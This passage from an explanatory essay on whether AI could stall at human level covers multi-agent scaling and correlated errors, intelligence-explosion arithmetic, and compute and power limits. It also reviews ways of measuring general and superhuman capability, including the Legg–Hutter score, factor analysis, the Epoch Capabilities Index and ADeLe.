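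The way teams were organised also mattered, because mistakes passed unchecked into the final result when members worked separately. By Kim and colleagues' measure, these teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator that checked the work. Extra agents also tended to make results worse on tasks where a single agent scored above about 45 percent. This could mean that teams will help less as models improve, but a high-scoring agent also has less room to improve on a fixed test. The 45 percent threshold is rough, since the statistical model behind these patterns explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance.

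The fixed budget makes this a hard test for teams, since five agents each get only a fifth as much computation. A developer with growing resources could give every new agent a full budget. But if every agent reads what every other agent writes, the number of messages grows roughly with the square of the group's size, from 90 among 10 agents to 380 among 20. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports this quadratic growth in token use. As agents were added, performance typically rose at first, then fell as their contributions became repetitive or contradictory. Accuracy on logic and abstract algebra fell substantially in larger groups, with one model's accuracy dropping about 27 percent between one agent and eight.

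A larger group can get more done even when it becomes less efficient. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) reports an experiment in which most models completed more tasks with 20 agents than with 10. But efficiency fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent in groups running Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 95.4 to 46.8 percent in groups running o3-mini, because the agents struggled to handle each other's requests in time.

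Human organisations reduce such costs with layers of management. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI organisations might need fewer layers, because an AI chief executive could, in a sense, talk to every employee. In *From Debate to Equilibrium* (2025), however, a single coordinator had trouble managing nine agents. With three coordinators and another model above them, the nine agents did 18.1 percent better than three agents with one coordinator. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also finds that structured coordination can keep these costs down.

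Better management doesn't help if the agents all make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure how many independent agents a group is really worth. If N agents have an average correlation of ρ between their answers, the group is worth

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.1, 30 agents are worth 7.7 independent ones. A hundred million would be worth only 10, because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ while ρ stays the same.

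In experiments by Bertalanič and Fortuna, 30 debating agents gave hardly more variety in their answers than one agent on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The agents had nearly always agreed before the debate began. On mathematical word problems they disagreed more at first, but debate made their answers so similar that 30 agents gave only as much variety as about 1.8 independent ones. Groups whose members just reconsidered their own answers kept the variety of about six. This similarity matters because the agents were not always right, and they tended to be right or wrong on the same questions.

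Debate corrected some individual mistakes. But agents improved about as much on the word problems when they saw other agents' answers to unrelated questions, so most of the benefit seems to have come from trying again. Only mixing models from three different developers raised the limit on a group's effective size. This is a problem for running millions of copies of one system, since the copies are likely to share blind spots.

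The experiments mostly used fairly small models and questions with short, definite answers. Every agent also worked on the same question, so an extra agent could add little except another vote. In a large project, 100 million copies could do 100 million different jobs, and the formula doesn't limit the total work they could do. Shared mistakes would still matter when copies checked each other's work, because a copy might miss the errors it would have made itself.

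A group of agents doesn't have to agree on an answer if something else can reliably check it. A million copies could attempt a proof in different ways, and one success would be enough. Adding agents should therefore help most with work that the group can divide or whose results it can check easily. It helps much less with choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for years which member was right.

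Human groups also gain from specialisation. Genewein and colleagues observe that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food. In today's AI groups, agents with different roles are often the same general model given different instructions, and most of the gains come from working in parallel. Groups of agents trained for different jobs might do better than those in the experiments, though Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear how much better.

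### Would AI researchers lift a plateau or only delay it?

A stall at human level might not last if the stalled systems could do AI research. They would be no better at it than people, but there would be many more of them, and one might find a method that people had missed. But research tends to get harder as a field matures. Bloom and colleagues (2020), whom Genewein and colleagues cite, estimated that it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

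Genewein and colleagues reply that artificial researchers would be far easier to multiply. A company could run about 20 times as many within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, it could run 18 times as many after about 15 months. The same increase in human researchers took around four decades, or about 7 percent growth a year. Even if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose much faster than it did in chip-making, the supply of artificial researchers might keep up.

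This reply needs growth in effective compute to continue, and part of that growth comes from AI research itself. So the question is whether each improvement adds enough researchers to pay for the next. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion often summarise the answer in a number, r, which is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the total research effort. If the number of artificial researchers grows in step with efficiency and nothing else holds them up, each doubling takes

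2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r = 1.5, successive doublings might take 12, 9.5 and 7.6 months, so progress would speed up. With r = 0.75, they would take 12, 15 and 19 months. AI researchers would still be making progress, but it would get slower and slower.

Forethought doubts that a shortage of data would stop such an explosion, but says a shortage of computing power "could very plausibly block" it. Some new algorithms only show their full benefit in larger training runs. If algorithmic progress would be half as fast without growth in training compute, r would also be half as large, which is the difference between the two examples above.

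Experiments could also limit how much AI systems speed up AI research. These systems may have to train larger and larger models to test their ideas, and they need some of the same chips to run on. Adding more artificial researchers would then produce more ideas than anyone could test. Manufacturing better chips also takes time that faster thinking can't eliminate, so Amdahl's law applies to AI research as well. Genewein and colleagues expect such delays to dampen an intelligence explosion, but they consider it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers would make almost no difference.

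Whether those researchers could end the stall depends on what caused it. If good ideas had become rare, a much larger search might find them. If developers could no longer tell better answers from worse ones, they would first need a new way to check them. If Lerchner's abstraction barrier exists, every copy would face it.

The argument also assumes that the artificial researchers are as capable as human ones. A system that matched people at writing research code but chose poor experiments would speed up only part of the work, and people would have to do the rest.

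### Money, chips, power and deliberate pauses

Growth on this scale would be extremely expensive. A company that began by spending $10 billion a year on hardware and multiplied its hardware spending by 2.5 each year would be spending almost $1 trillion a year after five years. Investors are unlikely to pay this unless AI earns enough to justify it, and Genewein and colleagues consider those earnings hard to predict.

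The computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* compares this with other technologies at their fastest. Solar installation grew 1.5-fold a year in the 2000s, mobile phone use doubled each year in the early 1980s, and genome sequencing grew 3.3-fold a year between 2008 and 2015. The paper calls it plausible that AI's growth will continue at recent rates until about 2030, but there is no obvious precedent for sustaining such a rate for decades.

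Money can't always buy enough chips or electricity in time. If each instance needed one kilowatt, 100 million instances would draw 100 gigawatts, as much as 100 large power stations produce. More efficient algorithms would reduce this demand, which is one reason the estimate of algorithmic progress matters so much. Larger clusters of chips spend more time moving data between processors and memory, so doubling the number of chips may produce much less than double the useful computation. Data centres also need land, water and rare materials.

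These limits have no special connection to human ability. A shortage of electricity could stop progress while AI is still worse than most professionals or long after it has overtaken them. Human level might matter indirectly, because a system that could do most jobs would earn much more money for further growth. It would also give many more people a reason to oppose that growth. Genewein and colleagues think several of the obstacles they discuss would have to be insurmountable for progress to stop exactly at human level. They think it more likely, though with low confidence, that AI either levels off before AGI or moves fairly smoothly past it to a weak form of ASI.

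Governments or companies could also stop progress deliberately, perhaps after a serious accident or a public backlash against job losses. Genewein and colleagues mention licensing rules, compulsory safety tests and temporary bans as ways to do this. Competition makes all of these harder, because a country that slows down may fear losing economic or military power to one that doesn't, and developers may move to places with weaker rules. A government could choose to stop at human level, but that choice would be political, and the first sign of danger might come much earlier or later. Some existing rules instead take effect above a certain amount of training compute, which developers can measure before they know how capable the finished system will be.

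## One general capability or many?

To say that AI had stopped improving at human level, we would need a measure of its ability. In chess this could be an Elo rating, but there is no agreed measure for thinking in general. Reducing "more intelligent than humans" to a single score requires choosing a set of tasks, scoring machines and people on each, and combining the scores. These choices can change which system ranks highest.

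### The Legg–Hutter score and AIXI

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter produced the most complete theory of this kind. Legg and Hutter (2005), in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, define intelligence informally as "an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Universal Intelligence* (2007) develops this idea into the formula given earlier,

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

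which adds up the weighted rewards V that an agent π can expect in all computable environments μ. An environment is a world together with a task, such as chess against a particular opponent with a reward for winning, and the total reward in each one lies between 0 and 1. The weight depends on K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

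Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with K = 2 and weight 1/4, and a more complicated one with K = 5 and weight 1/32. Agent A earns 0.5 in the simple environment and 0.9 in the complicated one, so it scores 0.5/4 + 0.9/32, or about 0.153. Agent B earns 0.7 and 0, so it scores 0.7/4, or 0.175. B therefore counts as more intelligent, although it earns nothing in the complicated environment.

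AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, has the highest score that any agent can have. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it works like this:

1. It treats every computable environment as a possibility, and considers simpler ones more likely.
2. After each action, it compares what it observes with what each environment would have produced, and updates the probabilities.
3. It finds the plan with the highest expected reward across all the remaining possibilities, and takes the next action in that plan.

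This procedure also makes AIXI explore. It tries unfamiliar actions when what it learns is likely to increase its later reward, and stops once it has learned enough.

AIXI has the best average performance over all environments, but other agents can beat it in particular ones. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI, because Google's self-driving system starts with a lot of knowledge about our world and AIXI starts with none. Genewein and colleagues reply that AIXI is a method of learning, so a fair comparison would give it the same training data first. They accept that a more specialised method may still do better on a limited set of tests.

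### Why nobody can calculate the score

To find K for an environment, someone would have to check that no program shorter than the best one found so far also produces it. Some of those shorter programs will still be running when the checker gives up, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the score as only "asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates can get closer and closer to it but no finite calculation reaches it. They acknowledge that this makes a practical test difficult to build.

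Many people also dispute the weights. Legg and Hutter justify them with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on good decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. Someone who uses Occam's razor to choose between explanations might not want to use it to decide which abilities matter. A program that simulated a hospital or a peace negotiation would be very long, so the formula gives almost no weight to success at either.

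The weights also depend on the programming language, because an environment that takes 5 bits to describe in one language might take 2 in another. If a different language swapped the lengths in the example above, the environment where A excels would be the simple one. A would then score about 0.241 and B 0.022, so their ranking would reverse even though neither agent had changed.

A fixed-length interpreter program can translate any language into any other, so the choice of language changes program lengths by at most a constant. Mathematicians often ignore this constant, but a 100-bit interpreter could change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) concludes that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that a bad choice of language can make AIXI behave terribly. Hutter had helped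 to create both the score and AIXI.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that researchers could limit the tasks to those that interest people now or will in the future. This would make the score more relevant, but someone would have to decide which tasks those are and how much each one counts.

### What an average hides

Any average loses information, whatever its weights. A system that scores 90, 90 and 0 on three tasks has a mean of 60, and so does one that scores 60 on all three. The first system is useless for a job that needs all three skills, but much better than the second for a job that needs only one of its strong skills. Changing the weights can also change which system ranks higher. The first scores 67.5 if the first task counts double and 45 if the last task does, while the second scores 60 either way.

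An average can also hide which questions a system gets wrong within a single task. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compare a system that fails only on trivial questions with one that fails only on the hardest. The two systems may have the same average score, but if future questions are harder, the second system's score will fall and the first one's may rise. Dhar and colleagues would therefore measure how success changes with difficulty. They think researchers can use this to study how general a system is without assuming it has some inner quantity called intelligence.

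### Looking for a general factor

Psychologists have looked for a common quantity in the scores themselves. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. They find it with factor analysis, which researchers can also apply to AI models:

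1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. It is high if the models that do well on one also do well on the other.
3. Look for a hidden quantity, the factor, that could explain these correlations. Each test gets a loading, which shows how closely its scores follow the factor.
4. See which correlations are still unexplained, and add another factor if necessary.

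If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. If both are programming tests and their correlation is 0.95, they probably share a second factor, such as programming skill.

Early studies of language models found different numbers of factors. Ryan Burnell and three co-authors (2023) found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while David Ilić (2023) found only one. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that a few components were enough to summarise many models' scores on standard tests.

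In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham examined a larger collection of tests using principal component analysis, a similar method that finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The first component captured about half of that variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar for tests of science, programming and mathematics, so Burnham called it "general capability". Many models had no score on some tests, and he estimated the missing scores from the nearest matches in the data, which may have made the pattern look tidier than it was.

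The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored highly on it if they were good at tasks such as operating a computer but comparatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognised these as the strengths and weaknesses of Anthropic's Claude models, and Burnham named the component "Claudiness". Claude models had the five highest scores, and OpenAI models had the five lowest. This difference may have come from Anthropic's decision to concentrate on programming agents.

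Epoch AI has also compared models' rankings on different benchmarks, or standard tests. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. But some of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged 3 to 15, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, not because one ability produces both. Similarly, a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, even if developers had to improve each ability separately.

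### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark soon saturates and can no longer track progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) solve this by "stitching" together about 40 benchmarks, using results from about 200 models. If models A and B have both taken an easy test, and B and C have both taken a hard one, researchers can use B's results to compare A with C.

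Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The table compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4.

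| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once by finding the values that best fit the scores. It then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These numbers are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 that Celsius assigns to the freezing and boiling points of water, so an ECI is meaningful only in comparison with other models' ECIs. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR.

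The ECI has risen steadily. Ho and colleagues found that, on average, the best models improved each year by about as much as GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5. This shows that progress did not stop when older tests became too easy. But the ECI can't show that models have one general capability, because its formula assumes that they do. Ho and colleagues call this assumption over-simplified.

A rise in the index also doesn't mean that every ability has improved. Models can gain points by improving on only some of the benchmarks, and developers may train them specifically for the tests. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but according to its *Domain-specific ECI*, these are scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They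 can show that one model is unusually good at mathematics, but not that AI is improving faster at mathematics than at programming.

The formula would also work poorly for placing people and machines on the same scale. A test-taker with a higher C than another must have a higher expected score on every benchmark. OpenAI's o1 outscored people with PhDs on graduate-level science, but its successor o3 was far below the human average on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. No value of C could put these models above people on one test and below them on the other. Gemini 3 Deep Think later passed that average, so this kind of inconsistency can disappear as models improve.

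### Can a few factors explain jagged abilities?

The ADeLe Team, whose method rates how much each test question demands of 18 abilities, objects to the search for a few factors. It argues that the results of factor analysis depend on which models and tests researchers include. If everyone in a class can read, differences in reading won't explain who passes a history exam, although nobody could pass without reading. Similarly, factor analysis can't detect an ability that all of today's models share or all lack. It may detect that ability once new models differ in it, so the number of factors can change from one generation of models to the next.

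A narrow set of tests can also hide abilities. The ADeLe Team notes that Burnham used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. They think differences in models and tests largely explain why some researchers have found one factor and others two or three. Psychologists took decades to collect tests that represent human abilities well, and nobody knows whether the same tests would be enough for machines.

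Models' abilities can be jagged even if they have only one to three underlying capabilities, though ADeLe Team also call these two claims inconsistent. Jaggedness is unevenness relative to humans, while factor analysis compares models with each other. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on mathematics and 10, 15 and 20 on a board game. One factor explains all their scores perfectly. But if people average 50 on both tests, the best model is far above them at mathematics and far below them at the game.

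There is some evidence that such a gap exists. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI can learn from experience, and reported that AI struggled to do so. A factor analysis might miss this weakness if every model had it.

ADeLe Team are more convincing when they say that a single number is a poor predictor of performance on new tasks. Someone deciding whether a model can manage a warehouse needs to know how good it is at the skills the job requires, and the ECI doesn't provide that.

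### The case for many kinds of intelligence

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. In a passage quoted by The New Atlantis, he asks how we would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and several other animals by intelligence. Zoologists know a lot about how these animals' minds differ, but they have no evidence for such a ranking. The New Atlantis adds that dogs respond to human gestures and tones of voice in ways that chimpanzees can't, while crows are much better than dogs at using tools.

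Kelly shows that some minds have no natural ranking, but not that this is true of every pair. One mind could still be better than another at everything. The New Atlantis also concedes that people who are good at some cognitive tasks tend to be good at others, so abilities aren't always independent.

Eric Drexler, a researcher who studies the future of technology, separates two meanings of "intelligence" in *Why intelligence isn't a thing*. We call children intelligent because they learn quickly, and adults intelligent because of what they can do. An adult with a certain kind of amnesia may have great expertise but be unable to learn anything new. People normally learn as they act, but AI developers usually train a model first and use it afterwards. A single intelligence score might therefore combine two abilities that a machine can have to very different degrees.

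Drexler also thinks of AI as a pool of resources instead of a single being. One system can design proteins while another proves theorems, and a language model can pass work to either. If he is right, people could have access to superhuman ability at nearly every task without building a single system that can do them all. Testing models individually would miss this combined ability, just as testing employees individually would miss much of what a company can do.

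### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that AI moves along a line from narrow systems to human level and then to superintelligence. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which are far better than people at some things and far worse at others.

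Their main argument is that there is no natural way to weigh countless goals and environments against each other. Someone could invent a formula that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another equally plausible formula would give a very different result. Using humans as the standard doesn't solve this, because it favours whatever our species happens to do well. We learn languages easily, but we have poor working memories and can't sense electric fields in water as some fish can.

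Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a single test shouldn't settle how intelligent a machine is. A language model that does well on an IQ test may lack abilities that usually accompany a high score in people. Conversely, an image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may still be excellent at recognising other objects. Researchers can cause such mistakes by changing an image in ways that people can't see, and some experiments suggest that the classifier is responding to real patterns in the data. People also make perceptual mistakes, such as falling for optical illusions, and these aren't taken as proof that people are unintelligent.

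Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as our minds are built differently from AI. This is harder to accept, because a different design is a reason to expect different mistakes, but it doesn't imply that the machine's weakest abilities will stay below ours. Calculators work nothing like brains, and we no longer beat them at any part of ordinary arithmetic.

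### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, propose replacing AGI with a different goal. A Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) could learn to exceed humans at any task we can do, and could also learn useful tasks that we can't. The researchers would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, not by how many it already has.

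Goldfeder and colleagues believe that people seem general only because we don't notice what we are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is brilliant at chess by human standards, but writing a program that beats him is not particularly hard. The AI company leaders Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk object that the human brain is general in the same sense as a computer, since it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. This resembles Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

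Some researchers expect the best AI systems to be specialists. Given equal resources, a system that devotes them all to proteins should understand proteins better than one that must also learn to fold laundry. Training on several tasks at once can even make a system worse at each, because the tasks can require conflicting changes to its parameters. These researchers also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method is better than any other when averaged equally over all possible problems.

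The theorem is weak evidence here, because most of those possible problems are random and have no pattern to learn. Real tasks share a lot of structure, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks can help. In their argument about resources, they also assume that the generalist and the specialist have the same budget. But a company may spend far more on a general model, because it can sell that model to millions of customers. A general model can also use specialist programs as tools.

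Measuring learning speed has the same problem with averages. A system might learn chess in an hour and laundry in a year, and someone would still have to decide how much each counts. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open which tasks are useful enough to include.

### Being ahead without a single scale

*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI could surpass us even though intelligence is not one quantity. Animal intelligence isn't one quantity either, and humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees. AI systems could have their own limits and weaknesses and still get similarly far ahead of us.

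Simple arithmetic supports the logic of this reply. Suppose people score 50, 70 and 40 on three tasks. A machine that scores 80, 95 and 60 has a higher average under any weights, as long as none is negative, so we can say it is better at these tasks without a theory of intelligence. For a machine that scores 99, 95 and 30, the result depends on the weights. It leads by about 75 to 53 on a simple average, but falls slightly behind if the third task counts for four fifths of the total and the other two share the rest equally.

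An AI could therefore be superintelligent even if there is no single scale of intelligence. It would need a large lead on virtually every cognitive task, which allows a few exceptions, though people could disagree about whether a particular weakness is minor enough to be one. Humans lead chimpanzees in this looser way, since our technology gives us enormous power over them even though they are stronger and climb better. This shows that a broad lead is possible, but not that AI will achieve one.

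### Will different abilities keep rising together?

Burnham considers two explanations for the general factor in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so anything that increases it makes the model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want them all and developers pay to improve each one.

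| View | What it predicts as AI improves | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One deep ability | Scores rise together, even on unfamiliar tasks | Big gains on trained tasks but little change on others |
| Separately trained abilities | Scores rise together only where developers invest | Training in a few fields improves nearly everything |
| Strange intelligence | Remarkable strengths persist alongside surprising failures | The most capable systems stop having weaknesses below human level |
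| Specialisation | The best system for each important task is a specialist | General systems beat specialists that have similar resources |

An agent's Legg–Hutter score can rise because it improves a little in every environment or a lot in a few heavily weighted ones, so a higher score does not imply improvement across the board. Genewein and colleagues note that the score could rise smoothly with more computing power while progress on particular tasks remained uneven.

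The evidence so far is mixed. Early language models learned mainly by predicting text from the web, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks, which suggests that some abilities improve together. In Yang's study, reinforcement learning on mathematics also made models slightly more reliable at physics. But AlphaGo mastered Go without gaining any other skills, and developers now spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if general improvements were enough. Burnham thinks the Claudiness component is a little evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic's investment in programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

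Burnham suggests testing models on an unusual task they weren't trained for and checking whether their scores still follow the general factor. Outsiders can't easily do this because they don't know what was in the training data. New tests also tend to attract attention when the best models fail them, so the famous tests may make AI look weaker than it is.

The two explanations imply different kinds of plateau. If one deep ability drives progress and it stops improving, nearly all of a model's abilities should level off at about the same time, though some may already be far above human level and others below it. If developers have to improve each ability separately, progress could stop in one field for lack of training data while it continued in another. A fall in investment could still stop progress in many fields at once, even if no ability had reached a technical limit.

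## How to measure superhuman ability one capability at a time

To find out whether AI abilities level off together or one at a time, researchers have to measure them separately. Several groups have published methods for building a capability profile, which lists a system's score on each ability. But some of their scales end at human level, so a system far beyond that level gets the same score as one that has just reached it.

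### Ten domains and a percentage

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how close AI is to matching a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of factor analysis. Each of ten broad abilities is worth 10 points out of 100, and the tests resemble those that psychologists give to people. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth 2 points each, and one of its science questions asks for the net force on an object moving at constant velocity. Anyone can assess a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time rather than a fixed set of questions.

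| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

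GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, but none of the gain came from speed or from storing and retrieving long-term memories. The totals alone don't show this. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website, so the scores don't cover today's best systems.

Hendrycks and colleagues designed their scale to detect human-level AI. GPT-5 already gets all 10 points for mathematics, which the scale tests from arithmetic to calculus, and a later model that proved new theorems would get the same score. They write that current systems are "far smarter" than people on some tasks, but their scale can't measure how much smarter. This limit does no harm to the scale's intended purpose.

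### Percentiles of a human sample

Burnell and colleagues propose a profile that also has ten parts. Eight are basic faculties: perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, generation (producing speech, text or actions), metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once.

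A system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of a representative sample of adults that it outperforms. An independent party should check the tasks, which should be kept private so that no system has seen the answers in training. The tasks should also vary in format, so that the quirks of any one format have less effect on the score.

So far this is a plan. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for imaginary systems, and they say good tests are especially scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In March 2026, they announced a competition on the data-science site Kaggle to produce more tests.

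A percentile can't rise above 100. If the best person in a sample of 1,000 scores 80 out of 100 on a test, systems that score 85 and 99 get the same percentile because both outperform the entire sample. Burnell and colleagues mention a stricter standard, under which a system would have to match the sample's top score on every faculty, but they point out that the uncertainty of a maximum is difficult to estimate. The top score depends on who happens to take part, and another 1,000 people might have a best score of 76 or 90. Publishing raw scores next to the percentiles would at least show how far apart the two systems are, as long as the test has headroom left.

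### Rating the difficulty of the tasks

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate the tasks instead of ranking systems against people. They describe their method, ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026. It has five steps:

1. Experts write a rubric for each of 18 demands, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of a particular science. The rubric describes what a question at each level requires.
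2. A language model uses the rubrics to rate every question on all 18 demands.
3. Researchers test a model on the questions and plot its success rate against the level of each demand.
4. They estimate each ability from the level at which the model begins to fail, roughly where its success rate drops to one half.
5. A separate program learns from these results to predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly.

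Suppose a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly at reasoning level 2, 60 percent at level 3 and 30 percent at level 4. Its reasoning ability is the level at which its success rate falls to 50 percent. That is a third of the way from level 3 to level 4, or about 3.3. A question can also be hard because it requires obscure chemistry, so Zhou and colleagues try to control for a question's other demands when they estimate each ability.

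The ADeLe Team tested the program's predictions on 15 models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1. They measured accuracy as the chance that the program rates a question the model got right as more likely to be answered correctly than one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The program scored from 0.78 to 0.88 on new questions of a familiar kind, and from 0.73 to 0.85 on kinds of task it had not seen. A profile therefore remains useful on unfamiliar tasks, although a score of 0.8 means that the program still ranks one in five pairs of questions in the wrong order. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the ADeLe Team say that the method needs updating for the much stronger systems released since.

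The ratings also show whether a benchmark measures what its designers intended. For 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team compared the abilities the designers claimed to test with those the questions required. SciBench, a set of science problems, had the most overlap, but only two of the five abilities on either list were on both. Nine of the benchmarks had no overlap, including one named "Reasoning". A superhuman score on such a benchmark could easily reflect abilities other than those it claims to test.

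An ADeLe scale doesn't end at human level, because the rubrics define its levels without reference to a best human score. The levels also stay the same when researchers add new models, whereas the estimated difficulties in the Epoch Capabilities Index can change. The ADeLe Team argue that the frameworks of Hendrycks and Burnell lack such general scales and so can't predict performance as well. But to place a system above human level, researchers would still need people to try the same questions. They would also need questions that no person can answer, and a way to know the correct answers.

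### How large a lead?

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a direct measure of superhuman performance. It scores AI systems on ten axes, such as planning, memory and economic output, and combines the scores by multiplication, so a zero on any axis makes the whole score zero. Under such a rule, GPT-5's profile in the table above would score 0 instead of 57, because it has no points for storing memories. Each axis runs from 0 to 1, and anything above its upper reference point counts as 1. If that reference point is an expert team, the axis can't show whether a system outperforms that team.

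For superintelligence, Chojecki therefore adds a separate comparison with teams of experts who work under the same conditions. Tasks belong to families, and in each family the system's superhuman margin is

m = d / (s / √n),

where d is its average lead over the experts, s is the standard deviation of its lead from task to task, and n is the number of tasks. Chojecki suggests a threshold of 2, which a system no better than the experts would rarely reach by luck. Coverage is the share of families in which the system passes. A superintelligence needs a coverage of at least 0.95, and it must also meet conditions on cost and self-improvement. Another clause requires it to pass in every family, which would make the coverage 1, and Chojecki acknowledges the overlap.

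The next table works out the margin on a test with a maximum of 100 points, with a standard deviation of 10 throughout.

| Tasks | Average lead | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 points | 2 | Passes |
| 25 | 0.4 points | 0.2 | Fails |
| 2,500 | 0.4 points | 2 | Passes |
| 2,500 | 4 points | 20 | Passes |

The same system, with a lead of 0.4 points, fails with 25 tasks and passes with 2,500. The margin measures how sure we can be that a lead exists, and with enough tasks we can be sure of a lead too small to matter. A claim of superintelligence should give the size of the lead and its uncertainty range, because superintelligence requires a large lead. A 95 percent range would run from about 0 to 8 points in the first row and from about 0 to 0.8 in the third.

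Even a lead in points can mislead if experts already score close to the maximum. If they average 98 out of 100, no system can lead by more than 2 points. Dividing the lead by the number of points available above the expert average would help. Chojecki does something similar to measure how much a team of agents gains over a single agent, but not to measure the superhuman margin.

Coverage depends on how researchers divide up the tasks. If they split mathematics into 19 families and put all social skills into one, a system with no social skills could still have a coverage of 0.95.

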